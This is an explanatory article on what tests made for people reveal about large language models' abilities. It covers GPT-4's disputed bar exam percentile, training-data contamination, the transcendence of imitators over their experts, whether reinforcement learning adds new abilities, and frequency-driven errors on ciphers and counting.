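# Inferring what AI models can do from tests made for people

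## What does it mean to infer a model's abilities from tests made for people?

A large language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. Developers, customers and governments want to know what a model can do before they release it or rely on it, so they usually give it a test, such as a school exam, a professional licensing exam or a set of programming puzzles. People designed most of these tests, often for human candidates, and wrote most of the text the models learned from. Even so, a model may reach its answers in a way no human candidate would, and then it is unclear what a high score shows about its abilities.

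### How developers make a language model

Developers start with pre-training, for which they gather a very large body of text and use software to cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is near zero when that probability is high and grows as the probability falls. The software adjusts the model's numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole body of text. The model learns whatever law or chemistry helps it predict the next token, without being taught either as a subject.

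A language model's training loss gives every token equal weight, but tests made for people draw on the few tokens that people care most about. The LessWrong essay *measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks is ...* uses the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of _". A human reader would see the missing word as knowledge worth testing, but training gives just as much weight to predicting "capital" after "the". According to the essay, GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, already beat people at next-token prediction in general, and people could hope to beat it only on the few tokens they care most about.

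After pre-training, a model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model's answers are scored and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's judgements. Developers have since added tasks that a program can mark, such as code that must pass its tests, so part of the training no longer involves imitating people.

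OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives almost no detail about the model's training beyond saying that pre-training was followed by RLHF. It does report that the pre-trained model did as well on average as the finished one on multiple-choice exam questions. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from predicting text. This conclusion may not apply to later models, which have had other training.

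### From a score to a claim about ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. A model's performance is its score under given conditions. A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people on the same tasks, and the group must be stated because the baseline depends on it. A model's capability, or ability, is what it can do under some feasible way of asking or equipping it, whether or not it did so on a particular test.

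No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* cites the Harvard assessment scholar Daniel Koretz for an old principle of educational testing, that a score means nothing by itself and is useful only for the inferences it supports. People are tempted to draw three inferences from a single good score, and each can be wrong for a different reason.

One inference is from a model's answers on a test to a broader ability. For example, if a model correctly answers a test's contract-law questions, we might infer that it can answer other contract-law questions. This inference fails if the model saw the test questions, or close variants of them, in training. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a clear case in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces,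 a website for programming contests, but none out of ten recent easy ones. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested it on problems from different weeks of 2021, it regularly solved easy ones dated before 5 September but none dated after 12 September.

People also use a model's ability in one task to infer that it can do different tasks. For example, they might infer that a model that knows contract law can advise a client. This kind of inference often works for people, because passing an exam usually depends on knowledge that the exam doesn't test. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, gave VentureBeat an example from zoology. Every student knows that an animal is born, lives for a while and dies, so biology exams don't ask about it, but anyone running a laboratory or a barnyard needs to understand it. A model can pass the exam without knowing what the examiners took for granted,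 so the inference fails when the new task requires something that all human candidates have and the model lacks.

The boldest inference is from scores within the human range to abilities beyond it. A model's rise from the bottom tenth of candidates to the top tenth on a law exam in one release doesn't show that the next release will be a better lawyer than anyone alive. A percentile is only a rank within a group of people. It doesn't measure ability in units, and it stops at 100. Examiners also write questions whose answers they know, so a perfect score can't distinguish a model that equals the best candidate from one that is far better. And even if legal knowledge and legal judgement rise together among people, they may not do so above the human range.

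### The bar exam result of 2023

Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but its bar exam result is still the best-documented case of people concluding more from a score than the evidence supported. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, the licensing test for lawyers in many American states, and put this at about the 90th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, at about the 10th percentile.

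The exam takes twelve hours over two days. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and half from six essays and two "performance tests", in which the candidate receives a file of legal materials and drafts a document from them. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulation in detail and reports a total of 297, one point below OpenAI's. GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against a student average of 68.0%, and averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the written parts, where 4 is generally a pass. Its total is comfortably above the passing score in most participating states, which is 270 or lower.

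The percentile was another matter. The examiners publish no official distribution of total scores, so anyone who wants a rank has to borrow a comparison group. The researchers had used a chart from the Illinois exam of February 2019. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, pointed out that most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. His estimates change a good deal with the group:

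| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| All first-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Illinois published charts for the February and July groups. For the other two Martínez had to reconstruct the distribution. He assumed that first-time scores follow a normal curve with a mean of 287.6, twice the published mean of the multiple-choice half. He then found the standard deviation from σ = (*x* − μ)/*z*, where *x* is the passing mark, μ is the mean and *z* is the point on the standard normal curve below which the share of candidates who failed would lie. On the resulting curve about 31% of first-timers score below 270 and about 62% score below GPT-4. Take away everyone under 270,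 and the share of successful candidates whom GPT-4 beat is (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45%. (His abstract gives 48% for this figure. The arithmetic favours the 45% in his tables, which is also the number that *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) repeats.)

Katz and Bommarito rejected the criticism. They told Reuters, in *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that the 90th-percentile estimate was, if anything, conservative, because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Martínez's criticism seems stronger, because few readers who see "top 10% of test takers" would assume that most of those test takers had already failed once. But his own figures are less certain than they look, since they rest on an assumed curve and on pass rates from New York alone.

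The multiple-choice half of the score holds up well as evidence of legal ability, whatever the score's rank. Martínez reran it fifty times and got 75.6%. OpenAI checked the questions for overlap with its training data and found none. Narayanan and Kapoor considered that method weak. It searched for three random 50-character strings from each question, so it would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed. The essay questions, at least, date from July 2022, after the training data ended.

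The wording of the request made more difference. With a bare instruction to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% right. With worked examples and a carefully laid-out prompt it got 79.5%. Among people who passed the exam, that is the distance between the 48th percentile and the 82nd, for one model on one set of questions. (Drawing out a model's best in this way is called elicitation.)

The written half is weaker evidence. Two of the study's authors marked the essays by comparing them with sample good answers. They had no official rubric and no training as bar graders, and at first they knew whose work they were marking. Outside lawyers, however, later gave blinded samples the same marks or higher. GPT-4 had also received the parts of each essay question one at a time, with the wording lightly tidied. It would still have passed with an essay score nine points lower, but Martínez calculates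 that such a score would put it below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers on the written half.

People immediately drew conclusions about legal work from GPT-4's bar exam result. Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), a press release from Katz's university, announced that an AI program could perform "complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". The exam was weak evidence for this. As Martínez notes, it covers general principles rather than the law of any one state, and practising lawyers do not spend most of their time answering multiple-choice questions. People also take the exam without reference materials, while a model can draw on a compressed version of the huge body of text it was trained on. The writing tasks are closer to what lawyers do, and GPT-4's ranking was lowest on these.

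Some evidence points the other way. The performance tests ask candidates to set aside the law they know and work only from an invented jurisdiction's materials. Katz and colleagues had expected GPT-4 to cite real law instead, but it largely did not. They still warned that it could invent sources and misread facts, and advised keeping a person in the loop. None of this measured how well GPT-4 does a lawyer's job. Reiter (2025), in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*, cites a review of AI in law for the point that the abilities with the most impact on legal practice are the hardest to measure.

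GPT-4's bar exam score provided no evidence about ability beyond the human range, even though the model's speed was already outside that range. GPT-4 finished in six minutes an exam for which people get twelve hours, according to *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* (Alexander, 2024), but the bar exam awards no points for speed.

### Abilities with a different shape

OpenAI's report lists the bar exam result in a long table of test scores, and the other scores are odd by human standards. GPT-4 ranked near the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination but near the 54th on the writing part. GPT-3.5 had done equally well on the writing part. GPT-4 scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, an American school mathematics contest, and 30 on the AMC 10, the version for younger pupils.

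Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that models' abilities probably have a different "shape" from human ones, meaning that the mechanism and the pattern of successes and failures both differ, even where the average scores match. They cite a counting task on which GPT-4 did much worse when the right answer was a number rare in text, such as 83, than when it was a common one, such as 100, although a person who can count to 100 can also count to 83. They also cite a strength: Gemini 1.5, a Google model, could translate into Kalamang, a language new to it, using teaching materials supplied with the request, while a person might need weeks of study to do the same.

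A few examples are usually enough to show whether a person can do X. If a model's abilities have a different shape from a person's, "the model can do X" needs a more careful definition. Anwar and colleagues offer three definitions.

- *Reliable behaviour over a stated domain.* They write this as *f*|<sub>*A*</sub> ≈ *g*: on the set of inputs *A*, the model *f* behaves approximately like the function *g*. If *g* is addition, *A* might be the integers. The attraction is that the claim has explicit limits, and mathematical tools can sometimes extend it from the inputs somebody tried to others nearby. The trouble lies in stating *A*. Integers have a sharp boundary, and "questions a tenant might bring to a lawyer" do not.
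- *A computation inside the network.* A model can add if some part of the network performs addition, whether or not that part is active on a given occasion. This suits anyone worried about abilities that could surface after further training. Its weakness is practical, since researchers still have trouble finding such parts and showing what they do.
- *A latent factor.* This is an unobserved variable that analysts infer from the way scores on many tests vary together across many models, much as psychologists infer verbal ability in people. A good factor may help predict results on tests nobody has run. But the statistics do not label their factors, and an analyst who names one "reasoning" may come to believe something false about the models.

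Anwar and colleagues do not favor one definition, and say that the pros and cons are poorly understood. The choice of definition still matters in practice, because two researchers who disagree about whether a model "has" an ability may only be using different definitions.

### Hidden strengths and unexpected failures

A capability gap is a difference, in either direction, between what a score led people to expect and what the model can do. A model with a hidden strength can do more than its score suggested. This is a safety concern because a developer might test whether a model can help someone break into computer systems, see it fail, and release it, and then a user might find a prompt that works. According to Anwar and colleagues, a low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, that it failed to pick up what the tester wanted, or that safety training suppressed an ability that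 is still there. Better prompts and further training can expose a hidden ability, but failed attempts, however many, can't prove that the model lacks it. For ordinary users the harm is milder, mostly that they do work themselves that they could have given to the model.

The opposite case is an unexpected failure, where the model does worse than people expected from its score. Users are the first to be harmed. Martínez feared that the publicity around the 90th percentile figure would lead judges to misapply the law, lawyers to commit malpractice and people without lawyers to represent themselves badly. Such failures also matter for safety, because some abilities are themselves safeguards. Anwar and colleagues mention recognising uncertainty and working out what a person intends. A developer may rely on a model to notice ambiguous instructions because it did so on a test, but the model may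 stop noticing them when the phrasing changes. Checking the output helps less when the errors are hard to predict. A senior lawyer knows roughly where a junior tends to slip and looks there, but doesn't know where to look when a model counts correctly to 100 but not to 83.

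## Does learning from human text limit a model to human ability?

There is a simple argument that learning from human text limits a model to human ability. In pre-training, a model gets a low loss for giving high probability to whatever a person wrote next. A perfect imitator would reproduce people's mistakes too, so a model trained this way should at best match the people who wrote its training text. If that were right, evaluators would have little reason to look for superhuman abilities in a model that had only been pre-trained.

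The main reply is that models are pre-trained to predict text, which can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors, and one line reads "8633 = 89 × 97". The writer could have picked two primes and multiplied them. To predict what comes after "8633 =", a model has to factor the number, which is far harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. Similarly, a scientist can copy a measurement from an instrument into the results section of a paper, but to predict that measurement, a model would have to know the result without running the experiment. So the loss can keep falling after the model is as able as the people who wrote the text.

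This refutes the argument as stated, but it doesn't show that models actually exceed human ability. Rewarding an ability doesn't ensure that anyone learns it. Lotteries, for example, reward predicting the numbers, and nobody learns to do that. A real model has limited size and limited computation per token, and it learns whatever lowers the loss most easily, which probably isn't factoring large numbers.

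A model can predict well without acting well. If it is continuing a weak chess player's game and predicts that the player will blunder, it will write down the blunder. Its moves will look like a weak player's even if the network could find better ones. So a model that imitates people might never act better than they do, even if it predicts text better than they do.

### People and models at next-token prediction

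Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, compared people and models on the same text in two experiments. In the first, 60 players each worked through a random passage from a collection of web pages, guessing each token and seeing the right answer before guessing the next. They made 18,530 guesses in all. The players were staff or advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour.

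The players were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), was right 56% of the time on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, an open model less than a thousandth the size of GPT-3, scored higher than every player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they scored between 26% and 32%.

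Models are trained to give a good probability to every possible next token, not just to name the most likely one. The usual measure of how well they do this is perplexity, which equals 2<sup>*L*</sup>, where *L* is the average loss with logarithms to base 2. A predictor with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing evenly among 20 tokens. A model's perplexity is easy to compute, but a person's can't be computed the same way because no one can state probabilities for about 50,000 possible tokens.

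The second experiment therefore estimated human perplexity indirectly. Its 54 participants saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one that a small model, GPT-2-small, had generated. They chose one of eleven probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. Each choice gives a ratio *r*(*x*, *y*), which is how likely the person finds token *x* compared with the true token *y*. Since the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1, the person's probability for the true token is

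*h*(*y*) = 1 / Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *r*(*x*, *y*).

A few likely tokens make up almost all of that sum, so the researchers sampled tokens from GPT-2-small and weighted the answers to correct for the sampling. From 1,640 comparisons, they concluded that people were worse than GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters.

The perplexity result is the weaker of the two. It covers only 120 positions in the text and assumes that all participants have the same probabilities in mind. People who are bad at putting numbers on their beliefs also score worse, which Shlegeris and colleagues say probably explains part of the human score. In the guessing game, players were at a disadvantage because they had never studied how the software splits text into tokens. When the researchers kept only the 62% of tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They think some people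 might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best people would be very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

Some readers objected that the contest was unfair. Go programs are called superhuman by comparison with professionals who trained for years and are the best of a large population, and nobody has trained like that to guess tokens. The experimenters agreed that it would be interesting to see how good people could get if token-guessing were a competitive sport. They guessed that its champions would still lose to GPT-3, but were unsure about GPT-2. Other readers said that the task misses what people want from a language model, since GPT-2 wrote much worse than a person. The experimenters answered that they had wanted to compare people and models on the task the models train for. They explained the mismatch by saying that predicting well requires weighing all the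 plausible continuations, while writing coherently requires only one reasonable one.

Evidence from outside the game also suggests that language models predict words better than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a neuroscience study by Goldstein and colleagues, in which 50 people together correctly guessed 28% of the next words in a podcast and GPT-2 correctly guessed 36%. Oh and Linzen (2026) offer more indirect evidence. Psychologists use language models to explain reading behaviour because readers also predict upcoming words. In the last few years, the models have become better at predicting words but worse at explaining how people read. Oh and Linzen argue that this is because current models predict much better than human readers can.

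So even a fairly small model is better than the people it learned from at predicting the next word, which is the task it is trained on. But people don't use models for next-word prediction itself, and these results don't show whether a model can exceed people at what they were trying to do when they wrote.

### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

Researchers use the word transcendence for a model that learns to imitate a group of people and then scores above every individual in the group. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, define it formally. Take *k* experts, *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>*k*</sub>. Given an input *x*, such as a question or a chess position, each expert produces each possible output *y* with some probability. A reward *r*(*x*, *y*) measures how good the output is. The expected reward *R*(*f*) is the average of *r*(*x*, *y*) over the inputs in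 the test and over the outputs that *f* might give. Writing *f̂* for the trained model, transcendence means that

*R*(*f̂*) > max<sub>*i*</sub> *R*(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>).

In words, the model's expected reward on the test is higher than that of its best expert.

Zhang and colleagues first prove a version of the ceiling argument. They assume that the model has unlimited data and that every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question. The model with the lowest loss then gives each answer the same probability as a randomly chosen expert would. Its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which is lower than the best expert's unless all the experts are equally good.

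A model can escape this limit through a setting called temperature, which controls how software picks an answer from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software draws each answer with the probability the model gives it. As the temperature falls towards zero, the software picks the most probable answer more often, until it picks only that answer. The most probable answer is the one that most experts would give, so a low temperature works like a majority vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outperforms the best expert at low enough temperatures if and only if the majority vote does.

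Whether it does depends on how the experts go wrong. Suppose eleven experts answer yes/no questions and each is right 60% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them is also right 60% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least six of them are. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

Σ<sub>*j*=6…11</sub> C(11, *j*) × 0.6<sup>*j*</sup> × 0.4<sup>11−*j*</sup> ≈ 0.753,

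where C(11, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* experts out of eleven. The vote is right about 75% of the time, and with 101 such experts it would be right about 98% of the time. Now suppose that all eleven learned from the same faulty textbook, so that they are right together on 60% of the questions and wrong together on the other 40%. The vote is right 60% of the time, and adding more experts changes nothing.

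To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained three models on human chess games from a set of about a billion on Lichess, a free chess server. Each model had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. It never saw a board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

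With the temperature close to zero, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. This put the first model 500 points above the best player it had learned from, a lead that gives an expected score of about 95% under the usual rating formula. The model capped at 1500 did not rise above its cap. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of diversity in its data, since voting only helps when players make different mistakes. Most of the gain in the other two models came from a small share of positions. This is consistent with weak players playing reasonably until they blunder, each in a different place, and the vote removing the blunders. The experiment is good evidence that imitators can surpass the players they learn from, but 1500 is still an amateur rating, so it gives no reason to think that they can reach a high level of play.

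### Denoising, selection and generalisation

Voting is only one way for a model to outperform the experts it learned from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three ways in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and they tested each on a network of invented facts. They kept the structure of a real database but replaced its people and places with fictional ones, so the model couldn't already know the answers. They then simulated experts who knew some of the facts and had the rest wrong. They trained the model on sentences these experts generated, of the form "The capital of X is Y", and then asked it to complete facts.

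The researchers call the voting route *skill denoising*. It needs experts whose errors are uncorrelated, test questions of a kind that the experts covered, and a low temperature. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got over 80% right. Although 80 of the 100 experts are wrong about any given fact, their answers scatter over many different names, while the 20 who know the fact all give the same answer, which is usually enough to win the vote. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1, accuracy fell to about the share of facts that a single expert knew.

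People often hold the same misconceptions, and then voting fails. *Skill selection* can still work if people write mostly about what they know. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer might each be right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each would score 70%. If they wrote equally often about both fields, a model imitating them at a temperature of 1 would also score 70%. But if the lawyer wrote nine out of ten texts about law, and the cryptographer nine out of ten about cryptography, the model would be right 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of the time, without any voting. The ceiling that Zhang and colleagues proved doesn't apply here, because the experts don't answer every question equally often.

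For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues state the condition as

E[(*r*<sub>*x*</sub>(*a*) − *r*<sub>*x*</sub>(*b*)) × (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0.

Here E is the average over test questions, *r*<sub>*x*</sub>(*a*) is how well expert *a* does on question *x*, and *g*(*a*|*x*) is the chance that a text about *x* came from *a*. So experts who are better on a question must tend to write more about it. This condition is necessary for transcendence but doesn't guarantee it. In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas, and each expert knew 1% or 10% of all the facts. With enough experts who kept mostly to their own areas, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy. It got worse as experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

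*Skill generalisation* is the most interesting route for anyone worried about superhuman ability, because no single expert knows the answer. For example, a question might ask for the capital of a person's home country. One expert might know which country the person comes from and another might know that country's capital, so the model has to combine the two facts. To do this, it needs a shared way of representing what different experts know, and training examples varied enough that learning to combine facts is simpler than memorising each combination.

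The results were much weaker. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on 80,000 examples of joined facts, each from within one expert's area. It then answered 34% of questions that crossed areas correctly, compared with 20% for simple guessing strategies. Rewording the single facts in various ways raised this to 37%. The model knew nearly all the single facts, so most of its errors came from failing to combine them. When the researchers let it write out the middle step, it got over 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the step down turns the problem back into one of selection, since some expert knows each half.

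These experiments used short template sentences and simulated experts, so we can't infer from them how far a real model could exceed human ability. That would depend on how often the people who write about a topic share errors and how often they write about things they don't understand. The theory also treats all text as the answers of experts, so it doesn't account for text such as a table of measurements that nobody could have predicted.

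A larger gap is skill discovery, which Abreu and colleagues say their framework doesn't cover. This is when a model finds a method that no expert knew any part of. In all three routes, the experts together already have all the knowledge the model uses. Solutions to open mathematical problems suggest that skill discovery can happen, but the theory doesn't explain when.

### Move 37

Game-playing programs have discovered new skills through reinforcement learning. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Go players learn from childhood to play this move on the third or fourth line from the edge of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts, David Silver of DeepMind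 recalled that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. The move proved strong, AlphaGo won the game, and players now treat the idea as ordinary Go knowledge.

Reinforcement learning in Go can surpass human players because the rules determine who has won. The program plays against itself, keeps what wins and builds on it over millions of games, and no person has to recognise a good move. Silver describes this process in AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Over 40 days of training, it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had worked out over thousands of years, then replaced some of them with its own, which professionals now study.

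Another case from Dharna and colleagues suggests that starting from human examples, as a language model does with human text, wouldn't have prevented the discoveries. Diplodocus, a program from Meta, plays a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players can't talk. Its training relied heavily on human play, but it still found strategies that experienced players avoid, such as building a navy for Germany, which people play as a land power. An expert who played against it called this "extremely unintuitive" but very effective.

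Dharna and colleagues conclude that algorithms driven by reward can create new knowledge. This seems clearly right for games, but language models are a harder case. A game of Go has a few hundred possible moves at each turn and always ends in a result, whereas an attempt at a mathematical proof can go wrong in endless ways and may never produce anything worth rewarding.

### Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities?

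Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model tries each problem several times and learns only from its own attempts, so if it never solves a problem, it gets no reward and learns nothing from that problem.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning adds to what a model can already do. They compared trained models with their "base" versions from before the training, which had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, mainly on mathematics but also on code and on problems with pictures.

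With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better than the base models, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On one set of science and mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems the model solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved within 256 attempts fell.

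Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But in 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only A.

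The evidence suggests that base models weren't just guessing. Guessing was a concern on the AIME, an American contest that Yue and colleagues used, because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would get the right answer at least once about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the AIME, the base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The code results also count against guessing, because passing a full set of software tests by luck is nearly impossible.

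Yue and colleagues also checked, on only two problems, whether the trained model's solutions were new to the base model. They measured the probability the base model assigned to each solution and concluded that it was quite likely to produce them itself. They got a different result with distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. The distilled model beat its base at every number of attempts, so it had learned to do something its base couldn't.

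*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Training commits the model to one way of answering, and if that way is wrong for such a problem, the model no longer solves it even occasionally. Training can do little harm on problems that the base model never solves.

Other researchers think that reinforcement learning can do more. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) cites 2025 experiments on artificial tasks, such as combining given numbers to reach a target, in which pass@*k* rose substantially after training. The paper argues that a model can practise small steps it already sometimes gets right, then combine them into solutions that the base model didn't have.

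A model can become able to solve long problems just by getting more reliable at each step. If a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it gets the whole solution right about eight times in a trillion attempts, which in practice means never. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

Training can also be arranged so that the model always has something to learn from. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for a curriculum in which a model works up to problems it couldn't solve at first. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the dispute unresolved. It says the evidence is best summarized as showing that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do, and may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its competence.

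Part of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities is about what counts as an ability. Yue and colleagues count a model as able to solve a problem if one attempt in several hundred succeeds. By that standard, much of what reinforcement learning adds is reliability, but a user who asks once and needs a correct answer would call the same change a new ability.

Their results are also a poor guide to the largest current models. They studied fairly small models with modest training, on problems that the model answers in a single response. They left open whether more training would eventually make a model more capable than its base model. They suggest that longer training, and tasks in which the model acts, sees the result and tries again, might lead to the kind of discovery that reinforcement learning produced in Go.

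## How do the abilities of models differ from those of people?

People don't learn to read by predicting the next word in trillions of words of text, as language models do, so models and people may well find different things easy. Evaluators usually test models on abilities that matter in people, which can hide weaknesses that only models have. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) started instead from what developers had trained the models to do, which was to predict text from the internet, and used this to work out which simple tasks should give them trouble. It then tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Both models are now old, but later work still builds on the method.

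### Errors that follow from predicting text

Bayes' rule, the formula for weighing evidence against prior expectations, explains why a text predictor might go wrong on a cipher or a sum:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The term P(input | output) is how well a candidate answer fits the question under the rules of the task. P(output) is how common the answer is in text generally. If a model has mastered the rules, only the right answer fits, and it doesn't matter how common that answer is. If the model is unsure of the rules, several answers seem to fit, and it tends to give the most common one. So the model should make more mistakes when the right answer is an unusual piece of text, even though the task involves no chance.

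McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online, because 1 is the obvious example, Julius Caesar used 3, and message boards use 13. They told GPT-4 which shift to undo and showed it an example. It decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and fewer than 3% with any of the others.

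GPT-4 was also better at the more common of two sorting tasks. It correctly put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which web pages mention about 150 times less often. It sorted numbers about equally well in ascending (82%) and descending (80%) order, which web pages mention about equally often, so reversing an order isn't hard in itself.

GPT-4 also did better when the answer was a more probable sentence. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of ordinary sentences and 13% of improbable ones. Its mistakes often replaced unusual wording with more common wording. For example, it decoded "collaborate with otters" as "collaborate with others". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode at all, it sometimes produced a famous quotation unrelated to the input, once the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

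This study also found that GPT-4 has trouble counting to rare numbers. Counting is a useful test because a number's size is easy to separate from how common it is. The researchers gave the models lists of 1 to 100 items. GPT-4's accuracy at counting words had a correlation of 0.84 with how often the correct number appears on the web, and 0.70 with how large it is. The researchers also chose numbers at least twice as common as the two numbers on each side. The four neighbours have the same average size as the number between them, yet the models did much better on the common number.

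Models had less trouble with unusual inputs than with unusual outputs. For example, in a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, encoding and decoding are the same operation because the alphabet has 26 letters. Yet GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences and encoded only 21%, so it did worse when it had to write gibberish than when it had to read it. Inputs mattered most when the model had to recall a fact. GPT-4 gave the right birthday for 99% of the most-mentioned public figures and 23% of the least-mentioned.

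The experiments had no human participants, so the contrast with people is inferred from the tasks themselves. For example, someone who can shift letters by one place and by three can also shift them by two. This reasoning seems safe for ciphers and counting but less safe for familiar words, since human proofreaders also misread "owl" as "own". The models also had to answer most of the questions without writing out any working.

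McCoy and colleagues point out that there is usually one way to get a question right and many ways to get it wrong. A model that answers correctly therefore looks human whatever its method, and a test made for people mostly checks for the mistakes people make. For example, a cipher test that used only sentences from ordinary newspapers would not reveal that GPT-4 fails on unusual sentences. This is one reason to doubt measurement invariance between people and models, the condition that test takers of equal ability answer alike whichever group they belong to.

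### What training for reasoning changed

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave o1 some of the same tasks as GPT-4 and found that much of the gap in performance between common and rare tasks had disappeared. GPT-4 could form an acronym from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. For o1 the figures were 100% and 99.9%.

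The probability of the answer still affected o1's performance. On shift ciphers, o1 scored 92% when the answer was a very likely sentence and 47% when it was a very unlikely one. It also used more tokens when the answer was unlikely, in all four tasks that varied answer probability.

Near-perfect scores can hide an effect, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They had o1 sort words that all began with the letter *i*, and it again did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also combined a rare shift of 12 with unlikely sentences, and o1 did worse than with the common shift of 13. Even on the acronyms, where it made almost no mistakes, it used far more tokens for the rarer, second-letter version.

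McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations. The chain of thought is generated text, so each step may lean towards common wording. Or the model may consider several chains and choose the one whose answer looks most plausible. They suggest that a model could avoid the problem by running code for such tasks, because a program shifts letters the same way regardless of the sentence's content.

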